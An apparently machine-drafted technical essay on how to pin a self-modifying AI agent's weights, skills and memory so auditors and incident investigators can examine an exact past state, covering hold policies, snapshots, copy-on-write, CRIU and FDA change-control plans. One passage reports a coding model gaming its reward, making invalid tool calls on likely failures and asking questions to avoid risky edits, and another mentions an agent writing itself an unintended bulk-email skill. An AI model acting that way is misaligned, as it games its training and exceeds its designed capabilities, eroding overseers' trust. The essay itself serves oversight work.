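# Pinning a self-modifying AI system to a fixed state for audit and incident investigation

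## Self-modifying AI systems and what pinning means

A self-modifying AI system is one whose own operation changes the weights, code, instructions or memory that determine its later behaviour. Until recently, few commercial products worked this way. A developer trained a model, released it, and served the same weights to everyone until the next release. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wrote that most providers still released a new model every few months. Jain called the practice at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, unusual because it sent new versions to users throughout the day.

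Pinning a self-modifying AI system means identifying one of its states exactly, preserving that state unchanged and keeping it runnable. If a product built on a fixed model misbehaves on Tuesday, an investigator can give the model the same input on Friday to help find out why. If the model modifies itself, the version that ran on Tuesday may no longer exist by then. A company can pin Tuesday's state while the live system continues to learn. This is difficult because the state is spread across many places, and often nobody knows which moment matters until it has passed.

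### The parts that change, and what writes them

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent on a language model whose 140 GB of base weights (roughly 70 billion numbers at two bytes each) never change. A 0.4 GB adapter, a small set of extra weights, adjusts the base model's behaviour. A training job rewrites the adapter every night from recent conversations. The agent also edits its own 300 skill files, which are written procedures for recurring jobs such as dealing with a parcel that never arrived. Its memory, 2 GB of notes on customers and past cases, grows and shrinks all day. A harness, the software around the model, supplies instructions and tools and carries out the agent's actions, including refunds.

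On day 40 the agent refunds a customer the shop owed nothing. Nobody notices until day 46, when the training job has already replaced the adapter six times.

The agent on day 40 is defined by its state, which is everything that determined how it would respond to the next input, apart from that input and chance. A typical agent's state has many components.

| Part of the state | Who or what writes it | How often it changes |
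|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The developer's training runs; in a few products, a training loop that feeds on live use | Months apart as a rule; hours apart in the fastest products |
| Adapter | A scheduled training job | Nightly in the shop's case |
| Harness code | Engineers; in some systems, the agent | At each software release, or in the middle of a task |
| Instructions | The operator's staff; in some systems, the agent | Whenever someone edits the prompt |
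| Skill files | The agent, background clean-up jobs, people who install skills | After a hard task or a failed test |
| Memory | The agent, other agents with access to the same store, scheduled jobs | Up to many times a session |
| Retrieval index, which decides what a search of documents or notes brings up | An indexing job | When the documents, or the indexing method, change |
| Current context | The user, the tools, the harness | With every message |
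| Sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters each reply | The operator, or a provider's defaults | Rarely, and easy to miss |
| Outside dependencies, such as a hosted model or a software package | Other organisations | On their own schedule |

A component's size is a poor guide to its relevance here. The base weights make up about 98% of the support agent's bytes but cannot account for any difference between day 40 and day 46. Such differences can come from the adapter, skills and memory, which total about 2.4 GB.

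Some of the records that shape an agent's behaviour would not normally count as memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry state from one session to the next, includes task ledgers, permissions, credentials and the trigger conditions that decide when an agent acts unprompted. If an agent issued a wrong refund after someone raised its refund limit on day 38, the permission record may explain more than the weights do.

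The hosted model in the table is hard to pin because the operator never holds its weights, and only sends text to another company's server and receives text back. The operator can record the model's name and version, but has to trust that the company will keep serving the same model under that name.

A write path is any route by which a system or its training process can change the system's state. To pin a system, an operator needs to know all of its write paths, and should not assume that they already do. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026), a paper on how agents store what they learn, includes among its research questions whether a deployment governs every path by which memories and skills change.

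### Why yesterday's question tests a different system today

A little notation makes the problem exact. Write sₜ for the state at step t, xₜ for the input and aₜ for the action. The system draws its action from a probability distribution that the state and the input determine:

aₜ ∼ π(a | sₜ, xₜ)

An update rule U then turns the state, the input and the outcome oₜ (the action and whatever came of it) into the next state:

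sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ, oₜ)

In a conventional chatbot, U does little more than lengthen the current conversation, and starting a new conversation clears that text. In the support agent, U includes the nightly training job, every edit to a skill file and every note in memory, all of which make lasting changes to the system.

Now suppose that an investigator, on day 46, pastes in the customer's message from day 40. The input x is the same, but the reply comes from π(a | s₄₆, x), whereas the question was about π(a | s₄₀, x). Put invented numbers on it: the agent of day 40 would wrongly refund this customer in 2% of tries, and the agent of day 46 in 0.1%. Fifty tries on day 46 will then turn up no wrong refund about 95% of the time. The investigator writes that the fault does not reproduce, which is correct about day 46 and close to worthless about day 40. (Fifty tries on the right state would also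 come up clean about 36% of the time, so chance is a problem even for someone who has the right state.)

The investigator also cannot work backwards from s₄₆ to the state on day 40. Training overwrites the old adapter, a deleted note may leave no trace, and many different states on day 40 could have led to the same state on day 46. Much of the difference between the two days came from other customers' conversations. Testing the live agent also gives it new inputs, so fifty test questions about refunds can end up in its memory and in that night's training data.

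### Models that learn from their own users

Cursor's products give U a concrete form. The Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In the simplified version of the training method that Jain sets out, a suggestion that the programmer accepts earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. A model that maximises reward will therefore make a suggestion only when it puts the chance of acceptance above a quarter. Training moves the weights θ along the gradient of the expected reward J:

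∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here R is the reward and s is the programmer's code. (Jain calls s the state; in the terms used above it is the input, and θ belongs to the state.)

The formula explains the pace of change, because the average on its right side is taken over actions drawn from the current model. Once the weights change, the records already collected describe an earlier model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect new ones. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. An operator cannot slow this cycle for an investigation without making the training worse.

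By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, its larger coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved set of weights), distils them into reward signals and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and deploys it if no results are significantly worse. At that rate, a fault discovered after six days, as the shop's was, could have entered 28 checkpoints earlier.

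Cursor reports small gains from one such comparison. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The failures along the way are more instructive for an investigator. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Engineers corrected the reward in both cases, so anyone who later looked for either habit in the current model would be examining weights that had since been trained against it.

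### Agents that rewrite their own code

Self-rewriting code predates the language models that made it practical. In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

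The system starts from a single coding agent, a Python program built around a frozen language model. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes that feature into its own code, which yields a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code; otherwise the system discards it. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs for an agent to fix, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, with a new agent produced about every four hours.

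These agents would be very easy to investigate because they ran in sandboxes, the researchers never used them in real development environments, and the archive recorded every surviving version and its parent.

Later systems modify themselves while working on a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, names Live-SWE-agent, from 2025, as the first software agent to evolve its own tools at run time. In *AgentEvolver* (October 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues keep the language model fixed but let a wider range of components change during a task. These fall into eight families: tools, skills, agents (including their prompts), workflows, connectors to outside services, environments, memory and plugins. They report that the system solved 600 of 731 tasks (82.08%) on SWE-bench Pro, a harder bug-fixing test, compared with 578 (79.07%) without evolution. It is unclear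 how much of that gap is noise, because the run was on a separate machine and its per-task results were not available for the paper's analysis.

The paper's description of state is more useful for pinning than its score. It separates the archive of all component versions from the map of versions active at a given time. A new component may go live provisionally before anyone has tested whether it works, so a list of approved versions is not enough to establish what was running. The state also includes the remaining budget, and an agent that has nearly run out of tokens may well behave differently from one that has plenty.

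In one of the paper's case studies, the system was building a website called ARKBOUND and produced a revised version of an agent with a changed prompt, but the intended change did not appear in the agent's running behaviour. An investigator who read only the stored file would have studied instructions that the agent was not following.

### Agents that edit their own memory and skills

An agent can change a good deal about itself by editing plain text. *Persistent Memory*, a documentation page for Nous Research's Hermes Agent, describes two small files, one holding up to 2,200 characters of the agent's own notes and the other up to 1,375 characters about the user. The agent adds, patches and removes entries as it works, but the harness copies both files into the prompt at the start of a session and does not update that copy during the session. After the first edit, the files on disk therefore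 differ from the text in the prompt, and a backup made at the moment of a mistake may contain a note that played no part in it.

Skills are even less restricted, and they can change while no user is present. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes can modify or delete any of its skills. After solving a complex problem, it may offer to save its approach as a new skill. A background process called the curator archives unused skills. The curator can also call a language model to patch and merge skills the agent has written, in a sweep that typically takes 50 to 100 calls, but this option is off by default. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), another design in which an agent writes its own skills, a failed test can trigger a rewrite of a skill file.

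Anthropic sells a hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, that works similarly. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that several agents can share, so one agent's notes can change what another does next. In May 2026 the company added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises memory between them. The operator can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). If the shop's agent worked this way, its memory on day 40 might well contain lessons from agents that had never dealt with the customer.

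*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example similar to the shop's trouble, in which a customer-service agent writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, a capability its designers did not intend. A skill for "goodwill refunds" could arise in the same way. The guide also warns of feedback loops, in which a flawed skill passes the agent's own tests and then shapes later skills. A system can drift gradually this way without any single edit looking alarming.

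### Audits and incident reviews

An audit checks whether a system meets some standard, and the auditor can choose when to check it. The shop agrees to take a snapshot (a copy of the state at one moment) at noon on Thursday, and the auditors spend three weeks on it. This requires little preparation, but the findings describe the agent only as it was on Thursday. Because the live agent gets a new adapter every night, it will have been updated 21 times by the time the report arrives, and someone will have to argue that the findings still apply.

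Six days after the agent approved the refund, the shop's investigators find that they need its exact state from that minute on day 40. The base weights are still available, but access to the adapter, skill files and memory from that day depends on what someone arranged beforehand, when there was no incident and no obvious reason to spend money on storage. A snapshot from the previous night may be close, and an event log, which is an ordered record of inputs, outputs and state changes, may supply the rest. If the shop overwrites the adapter each night and keeps nothing else, the adapter weights the agent used to approve the refund are gone.

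Investigators may need to look at more than the minute of the refund. If the agent wrote a faulty refund skill on day 31 and first used it on day 40, they need both dates, and they will discover day 31 only after examining day 40.

So incident review sets the stricter requirement. A company can satisfy an auditor by pinning its system on request, but to satisfy an investigator, it must already have been pinning the system routinely, without knowing which states anyone would ask for.

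### What it takes to pin a state

The first step in pinning a system is to identify its state with a manifest, which lists every part of the state with its version and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data change). A label such as "the production agent" is not specific enough. AgentEvolver comes close to providing such a manifest for its own components. It identifies each one by family, name and version, and it rejects different content under an existing version, so an identifier cannot come to refer to something else. Before each call to the language model, it also records the route attempted, the settings, the messages and the tool descriptions. Recording only the configured model name would not be enough, because a fallback route can send the request to a different model.

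Memory needs two entries in the manifest, one for its content and one for its implementation, which is the code that indexes and retrieves the notes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues distinguish between the two. If day 46's code searched the shop's 2 GB of notes from day 40, it could retrieve different notes than day 40's code would have, and the model could make a different decision.

A manifest identifies files but does not preserve them. The shop could use the hash of day 40's adapter to recognise a copy of the file, but could not rebuild the 0.4 GB of weights from it. To preserve the weights, the nightly job must write a new file instead of replacing the old one, and the background process that tidies up skills must be unable to delete the archived copies. The archived parts must also have been in use together, because an adapter from day 40 combined with a memory from day 41 makes a system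 that never served anyone. Existing tools help only partly. Anthropic offers an audit log of memory changes and a way to return to earlier versions, but it also lets developers redact content from the history, which they may have good reasons to do. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found more emphasis on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it, though their review is limited in scope and, by their own account, not a census.

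The last requirement, that the state stay runnable, is the easiest to forget because a full set of files looks sufficient. Investigators have to run the agent of day 40 to find out how often it would have granted the refund, or whether it would have done so without a particular skill. They need that day's harness release, the same software packages, hardware that can hold a 140 GB model, and a stand-in for the payment service so that the copy does not pay the customer again. Zhang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that archived source code can depend on packages and providers that change, and that reproducing a result also requires the inputs, the dependency and environment records, and the execution history. The shop holds its own base weights. If it had rented the model from a provider that withdrew it on day 43, it could have kept every file it had and still been unable to run the agent.

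## The case for stopping changes during an examination

The most direct way to pin a system is to stop it from changing. The operator closes every write path during the examination, while the agent continues to answer customers. Investigators can then study the deployed system itself. If they used a copy or a log instead, they would have to show that it accurately reflects how the deployed system behaves.

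A hold keeps sₜ at a single value s, so every reply comes from the same distribution π(a | s, x) and auditors can pool their tests into one sample. If a fault appears in a share p of tries, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires enough tries n that 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ reaches 0.95, or roughly 3/p. A wrong refund that occurs in 2% of tries therefore requires 149 tries, and one that occurs in 0.1% requires about 3,000. If the shop's agent gets a new adapter every night, 3,000 tries over three days are three samples of 1,000 from three different systems, and each sample has only a 63% chance of including the rarer fault.

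Ordinary conversations also provide evidence. The support agent handles 2,000 a day, and during a hold all of them come from the state under examination, so the shop can search them for the fault without staging tests. What customers ask about can still change, though. If a courier strike triples the number of lost parcels on Wednesday, the agent will pay out more refunds that day even though it hasn't changed. The shop can still rely on a finding about how the agent answers a given message, but perhaps not on one about how much it refunds per day.

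If the shop had stopped its agent from changing during the three weeks the auditors spent on Thursday's snapshot, their report would have described the agent customers were using on the day the report arrived. The report would have stopped matching that agent once the shop let it change again.

### How service continues

A language model can answer without learning. Inference, the process of producing a reply, reads the weights without changing them and takes in instructions, skills and notes as text. Lasting changes come from separate operations, such as a training job or a write to a file, which the operator can block while inference continues.

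| What changes the agent | During the hold | What goes to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly training job | Does not run, so the adapter stays as it is | Every conversation, with its date |
| The agent's edits to skill files | Files are read-only | The edit the agent tried to make |
| The agent's notes in long-term memory | Memory is read-only | The note, with customer and time |
| Clean-up and indexing jobs | Do not run | Nothing, since they can run later |
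| Staff changes to instructions, permissions and settings | Need the investigators' consent | The request |
| New harness releases | Wait | The release |

A hold applies only to state that persists after a conversation ends, because the agent cannot converse unless the current conversation keeps changing. It cannot cover a rented model, which the provider may update at any time. If an urgent security fix is needed during a hold, the honest course is to end the hold, record the change and start a new hold.

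If the shop closed the write paths by adding "do not save any memories" to the agent's instructions, it would change the state under examination. Blocking writes in the storage layer is better, but an agent that gets an error every time it tries to save a note may retry, apologise to the customer or look for another file to write to. The storage layer can avoid this by accepting the note, confirming it as usual and sending it to the queue. The agent must not be able to search or read the queue, because it could then use the queue as another memory.

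### What to do with 6,000 conversations

A three-day hold at 2,000 conversations a day leaves 6,000 in the queue. If the shop discards them, the agent learns nothing from those three days and has no notes on anyone who wrote in. The shop can apply them instead, but that is more complicated than it sounds.

Because of the hold, Monday's agent wrote the replies in all 6,000 conversations, whereas normally each night's training would have shaped the next day's replies. Training on these conversations after the hold therefore produces a different state from the one the agent would otherwise have reached. If the shop trains on rewards, as Cursor does, the queued records suit one large update because they all describe the held model. If the shop splits them into three nightly batches, the second and third will describe an adapter that it has already replaced. One large update can change behaviour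 more than a normal night's training, so the shop should test the result before customers use it.

The queue must also be applied in date order, so that a note from Wednesday that a parcel arrived overrides a note from Monday that it was missing. More seriously, if the examination finds a fault, the queue will be full of examples that the fault produced. Customers are usually satisfied when the shop pays them money it did not owe, so a training job that rewards satisfaction would teach the next adapter to repeat the mistake. The shop should not apply the queue until the investigators have finished and somebody has removed the bad examples.

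Companies that update faster lose more during a pause. On a five-hour cycle, Composer would miss about 14 checkpoints in three days. The gains that Jackson and colleagues reported were only a few per cent, so users might hardly notice one such pause, but a company that paused for every complaint would soon fall behind.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Medical device makers faced this problem years before anyone sold agents that edit their own notes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to apply again. Software that learns from patient data might make such a change on its own.

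The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce different outputs before and after a change. The AI software that the FDA had allowed onto the market by then was typically locked.

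Read literally, the definition would exclude most language-model agents even during a hold, because their replies are partly random and the same message can get two different answers. A hold keeps the probabilities of those answers fixed, which is the most an investigator can expect from such a system.

The FDA also divided adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns, for instance from new cases added to its training data, and the update comes later, when the manufacturer deploys the new version. A hold relies on the gap between the two. The gap is wide for the shop's adapter, so the training job could even continue overnight on a separate machine, provided nobody deployed the result. A memory note has no gap, since the agent can act on the note as soon as it has written it, so the queue creates one.

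### Approving changes in advance

Locking a device permanently would prevent it from improving, and requiring a new application for every round of retraining would be slow. In 2019 the FDA responded with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out future changes and the agency reviews them together with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA then published detailed guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current edition in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that, under the current edition, a manufacturer can make each change the plan covers without a new marketing application.

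Both editions recommend that a plan include the planned changes, the methods for making them and an assessment of their impact. A manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law, but once the FDA has authorized a plan, departing from it can break the law.

In the 2024 edition, the description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it, and specifies how often updates will come, whether software or people will release them, and whether every device gets the same update. The FDA advises manufacturers to keep the list short and include only changes they can test.

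The modification protocol then covers four matters for every change:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test data away from training
- which parts of the software it will retrain, and what will trigger retraining
- how it will evaluate the result, with pass marks set beforehand and comparisons against both the original device and the latest version
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards

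If a change fails its evaluation and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not release the change. In the impact assessment, the last part of the plan, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effects of the changes on one another, and their cumulative effect.

In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, an intensive-care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan for changes allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that meets these terms without applying again. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, which the original could not, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan contains no method for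 testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again.

US medical device law also requires some comparisons to be made against a fixed version. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker of the new one must compare it with the version the FDA authorized, before any changes made under the plan.

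Such a plan governs which updates go live, whereas a hold stops them. But the plan turns a device that learns into a series of fixed versions, each with test results, so holding the device only means postponing the next release. The shop could run its adapter this way, releasing each night's version only if it made no more wrong refunds than the original on a fixed set of test cases.

The 300 skill files are much harder to cover, because nobody can list in advance the edits an agent will decide to make. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates, but it acknowledges that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what the updates can change. It has not settled how to treat generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which sets no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled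 Medical Devices* (2026) gives October 19 as the deadline for comments. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA expects features including the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and orchestration logic to change after release. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) points out that another company often supplies the underlying model and may update it after the device is on sale. The medical precedent is therefore good evidence that a manufacturer can separate learning from updating when it controls the training, but weak evidence about agents that write their own memory.

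### A known fault stays live

A hold preserves the fault along with everything else. If 100 of the shop's conversations each day resemble the one on day 40, and the held agent still gets 2% of them wrong, a three-day hold will produce about six more wrong refunds. A shop can tolerate that, but a hospital with a faulty alarm or a company whose agent is sending customers' addresses to strangers can't leave the fault in place for three days.

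The usual reply is to roll back, which means sending users to an earlier, sound version and sealing the faulty one so that nothing can alter it. The FDA asks device makers whether they will have criteria or a plan for doing this. Rollback works only if the operator kept a complete copy of the earlier version and has good reason to believe it is sound. If the agent wrote its faulty refund skill on day 31, going back to day 39 leaves the skill in place. Going back to day 30 removes the skill, but it also removes about 16 days of notes on customers and does not recover money already paid. The shop could restore the old skills and adapter and keep the current memory, but nobody has tested that combination, and the memory may include notes that the faulty agent wrote.

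It also removes the main argument for a hold, which is that investigators examine the same agent customers use. Once customers are talking to the day-30 agent instead of the sealed one, investigators are in much the same position as if they had made a copy. A hold on the live system is therefore unsuitable for serious faults.

Milder harms need a narrower remedy. The payment service can keep every refund pending until a member of staff approves it. The agent's own decisions stay the same unless a "pending" message changes what it does next, so investigators can still count how often it decides wrongly. A safeguard like this only works where the harm passes through a tool the shop controls, so it can't prevent bad advice in the text of a reply.

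### The agent serves worse without new memories

If a customer reports a missing parcel on Monday and writes again on Wednesday, the agent will not remember her report. Temporary session memory solves part of this problem. The agent can take notes during a conversation and use them until it ends, when the harness deletes them or moves them to the queue. Within a session, this arrangement barely affects an agent like Hermes, because its prompt does not include new notes until the next session anyway.

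Some returning customers will still have to repeat themselves, and the shop can estimate how many from its own records. If 5% of conversations follow up on something from the previous two days, this will affect about 100 customers a day by the third day. The agent can spare them some of this by looking up refunds and replacements in the order system. But if it can also write free text there and read it back later, the shop has in effect given it back its memory. Fixed fields, such as the date and amount of a refund, carry less risk.

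### A hold that starts too late

A hold that begins on day 46, when the shop discovers the wrong refund, is too late because the adapter has already changed six times. This objection stands unless the shop already has snapshots or logs from day 40.

A late hold can still prevent further losses, such as the curator archiving an old skill or the agent rewriting a note it made on day 40. EU law has a similar aim in barring providers of high-risk systems from altering them before notifying the authorities. The shop should also suspend any routine that deletes old backups, because closing the agent's own write paths would not stop it. If one of those backups dates from the night before the refund, it will be more useful to the investigators than the held agent.

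## The case for copying the running system

Copying the agent avoids most of the problems a hold causes. The shop takes a snapshot, and the live agent keeps answering customers, writing notes and training every night. Investigators work on an isolated copy, which is a snapshot that runs apart from the live service and cannot act on the outside world. They can spend three weeks on it without 42,000 conversations piling up in a queue. If the fault is dangerous, engineers can repair the live agent within the hour, because the copy preserves the faulty version.

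A copy also allows tests that nobody would run on customers. To find out whether the refund skill from day 31 caused the wrong refund, investigators can delete it from one copy, leave it in another and send both the same message. They can let a copy train on its own conversations for five nights to see whether the fault gets worse, which a hold would prevent. They can also run each of the 149 tries needed to catch a 2% fault on a separate copy, so that every try starts from the same state and nothing the agent notes down in one can affect the next.

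Security teams already investigate ordinary software this way. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs in containers, which package a program with its files. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-2008* describes copying a suspicious container while it keeps running, then restoring the copy in a sandbox to analyse a possible attack. A learning agent is harder to copy than a web server because its state is stored in more places, some of which change during the copying.

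### Pausing the agent to copy it

The simplest method is to stop the agent, copy its state and restart it. The pause is roughly the amount of data divided by the copying speed. At 2 GB per second, copying the agent's 2 GB of notes takes one second. Copying all 142.4 GB would take 71 seconds, but most of that data doesn't need to be copied during the pause, because the base weights never change and the nightly job can save each new adapter as it writes it. The 300 skill files are text and add very little. Hourly snapshots would then stop the agent for 24 seconds a day, compared with about 28 minutes for full copies.

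The agent may be halfway through several replies when the pause begins. *ModelLess* (2026), a system for sharing GPUs (the processors that run most language models) among many models, stops accepting new requests, lets each reply in progress finish its current step, and saves the text produced so far. When the model resumes, the system restores that text and continues the replies. If any step of the copying fails, the model takes no requests until the system has restored or rebuilt it, so customers never get answers from a half-written checkpoint.

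For some agents, copying files between two actions is enough. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out the conditions. The controlling software must hold the conversation history, each action must run as a fresh program that has ended before the copy starts, and everything that lasts from one action to the next must sit in designated folders. An agent that leaves a background server running fails the test, because part of its state then exists only in RAM, the computer's working memory. (RAM has nothing to do with the agent's "memory", which is a set of notes on disk.)

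Harness software often has its own snapshot function, and an operator should check what it saves. Strands Agents' *Snapshots*, a documentation page for an agent-building toolkit, lists the fields a snapshot can hold, including the conversation and the agent's stored values. In the Python version, the standard preset leaves out the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. Loading a snapshot leaves any missing field at its current value. If the shop used this preset on day 40 and loaded the snapshot on day 46, it would get the old conversation under the new instructions, with no obvious sign of a problem.

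### Copy-on-write

The agent hardly needs to pause if the copy and the original can share data at first. Operating systems divide RAM into small blocks called pages. At the moment of the snapshot, the operating system gives the copy a list of the pages the live program is using, without duplicating the pages themselves. Before the live program changes a page, the operating system saves the old version for the copy. The snapshot therefore takes up extra space only for pages that have changed since it was taken. File systems can do the same with blocks on a disk.

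This works well for agents because little changes from one step to the next. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured coding agents as they searched for solutions to real software bugs. On average, a step changed 12.2% of the program's RAM and about 0.005% of its files. Their system takes a snapshot while the agent waits for the language model to reply. The agent's program makes a frozen copy of itself by copy-on-write, the file system seals the current layer of changes and opens a new one, and a slower copy goes to disk in the background. This takes 10.83 milliseconds on average and doesn't delay the agent, which is already waiting.

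Engineers must build the agent so that its program has only one thread and no open outside connections when it is twinned. DeltaBox therefore keeps all network connections in a separate program. Each frozen twin also keeps old pages in RAM. When the researchers set no limit on the number of twins, RAM use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

### Copying whole programs and whole machines

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), an open-source tool for Linux, can copy a running program that wasn't designed to be copied. It freezes the program and everything it has started, then writes their RAM, threads and open files to disk. Later copies need to include only the memory pages that have changed. According to CRIU's documentation, Kubernetes has enabled an interface for such checkpoints by default since version 1.30, and investigators can inspect the saved RAM, files and network sockets without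 running the copy. Inspecting a copy could show the shop which notes the agent had loaded when it approved the refund.

A virtual-machine snapshot also includes the operating system. Firecracker, software for running small virtual machines, saves the machine's RAM and the state of its emulated hardware. It loads RAM pages only as a restored copy needs them, and several copies can share one file. Firecracker doesn't save the disks, where an agent like the shop's keeps its skills and notes, so the user has to copy those separately.

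Dong and colleagues compared their own system with CRIU and three virtual-machine systems on the same coding tasks, and all of them took about a second or less per snapshot because they save only what changed. Dong and colleagues also report that E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, gives a snapshot time of about 4 seconds per GiB of RAM. At that rate, a machine with 8 GiB would take about half a minute.

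Restoring a copy of a running program also requires suitable hardware. *CRIU* (2024), which tested the tool on scientific programs compiled for a particular processor, found that a copy would restore only on a processor of the same family. An archive of plain files stays usable longer, so a team that saves RAM images should also keep the files separately.

### GPU memory

CRIU cannot reach a GPU's own memory, so it relies on the GPU maker's software to save that memory, as CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* explains. NVIDIA's tool, cuda-checkpoint, blocks new calls to the GPU, waits for submitted work to finish, copies the GPU's memory into ordinary RAM and releases the GPU. CRIU can then save the program as if it had never used a GPU. To restore the program, the tools reverse these steps.

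*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková et al., 2025) timed this combination on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, while it was training and occupied 54 GB of GPU memory. The checkpoint took 77 seconds on one H100 GPU, and the program was frozen for 50.5 of them. The tool blocks the GPU before it freezes the program, so a live service would probably be interrupted for closer to the full 77 seconds. Writing to storage took 47 seconds, so faster storage would shorten the checkpoint considerably.

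Copy-on-write would help more, but GPUs lack the hardware for it. *ParallelGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that imitates it in software. The system intercepts each small program sent to the GPU and infers from its arguments which blocks of GPU memory the program will change. If the snapshot still needs one of those blocks, the system copies the block first. The initial stop lasts less than a millisecond, and the rest of the copying runs alongside normal work. Because the inference could be wrong, the system checks it at run time and restarts the snapshot if it missed a block. The researchers did not see this happen in any of their applications. In a related test, they cut the interruption from moving a running 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model between two A100 GPUs from 7.9 seconds to 0.4.

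| Method | Measured on | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox (copy-on-write) | Coding agents; 4 virtual processors, 8 GB of RAM (Dong and colleagues) | 0.011 s, all of it while the agent was waiting |
| CRIU with a copy of the files | Same tasks | 0.57 s, of which the agent noticed about 0.09 s |
| Firecracker, changes only | Same tasks | 0.65 s |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | Same tasks | 0.84 s |
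| E2B (virtual machine) | Same tasks | 1.07 s |
| CRIU with cuda-checkpoint | Llama 3.1 8B in training, 54 GB, one H100 (Stoyanov and colleagues) | 77 s, frozen for 50.5 s |
| CRIU with cuda-checkpoint | Same model, one A100 | 146 s, frozen for 122 s |
| Stopping the GPU to move a model | Llama 2 13B answering requests, about 50 GB, A100s (Huang and colleagues) | 7.9 s |
| ParallelGPUOS | Same model and hardware | 0.4 s |

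The times in the upper and lower halves of the table are not comparable, because the coding agents' language model ran elsewhere and nobody copied it.

Commercial support lags behind the research. *Foundry* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's driver cannot yet save a kind of memory that GPUs use to share data, so it cannot be used directly to snapshot a model spread over several GPUs. This limit affects the shop's agent, because its 140 GB of base weights do not fit on one 80 GB GPU. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* still labels the company's own snapshot product experimental. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a user learned that GPU checkpointing does not work in confidential computing mode, which shields data from the machine's owner.

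The shop can do without GPU checkpointing. Its GPUs hold the base weights and the adapter, which are also on disk, and a cache of intermediate results, which the model can recompute from the conversation text. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) uses the same fact to restart failed servers quickly, leaving both the weights and the cache out of its checkpoints. GPU checkpointing is worth the trouble when a system changes its weights in GPU memory and does not save them as files. Cursor's five-hour cycle produces a saved checkpoint at every release, so even a product that retrains all its weights can do without GPU checkpointing.

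### Parts that never existed together

Suppose the support agent keeps a note that says "refund late parcels without asking". At one second past noon, it moves that rule from its notes to a skill file. A backup job copies the notes at noon and the skill folder three seconds later, so the copy contains the rule twice. If the job had copied the folder first and the notes three seconds later, the copy would not contain the rule. An investigator who tested that second copy would not see the mistaken refunds, and might wrongly conclude that the rule did not cause them.

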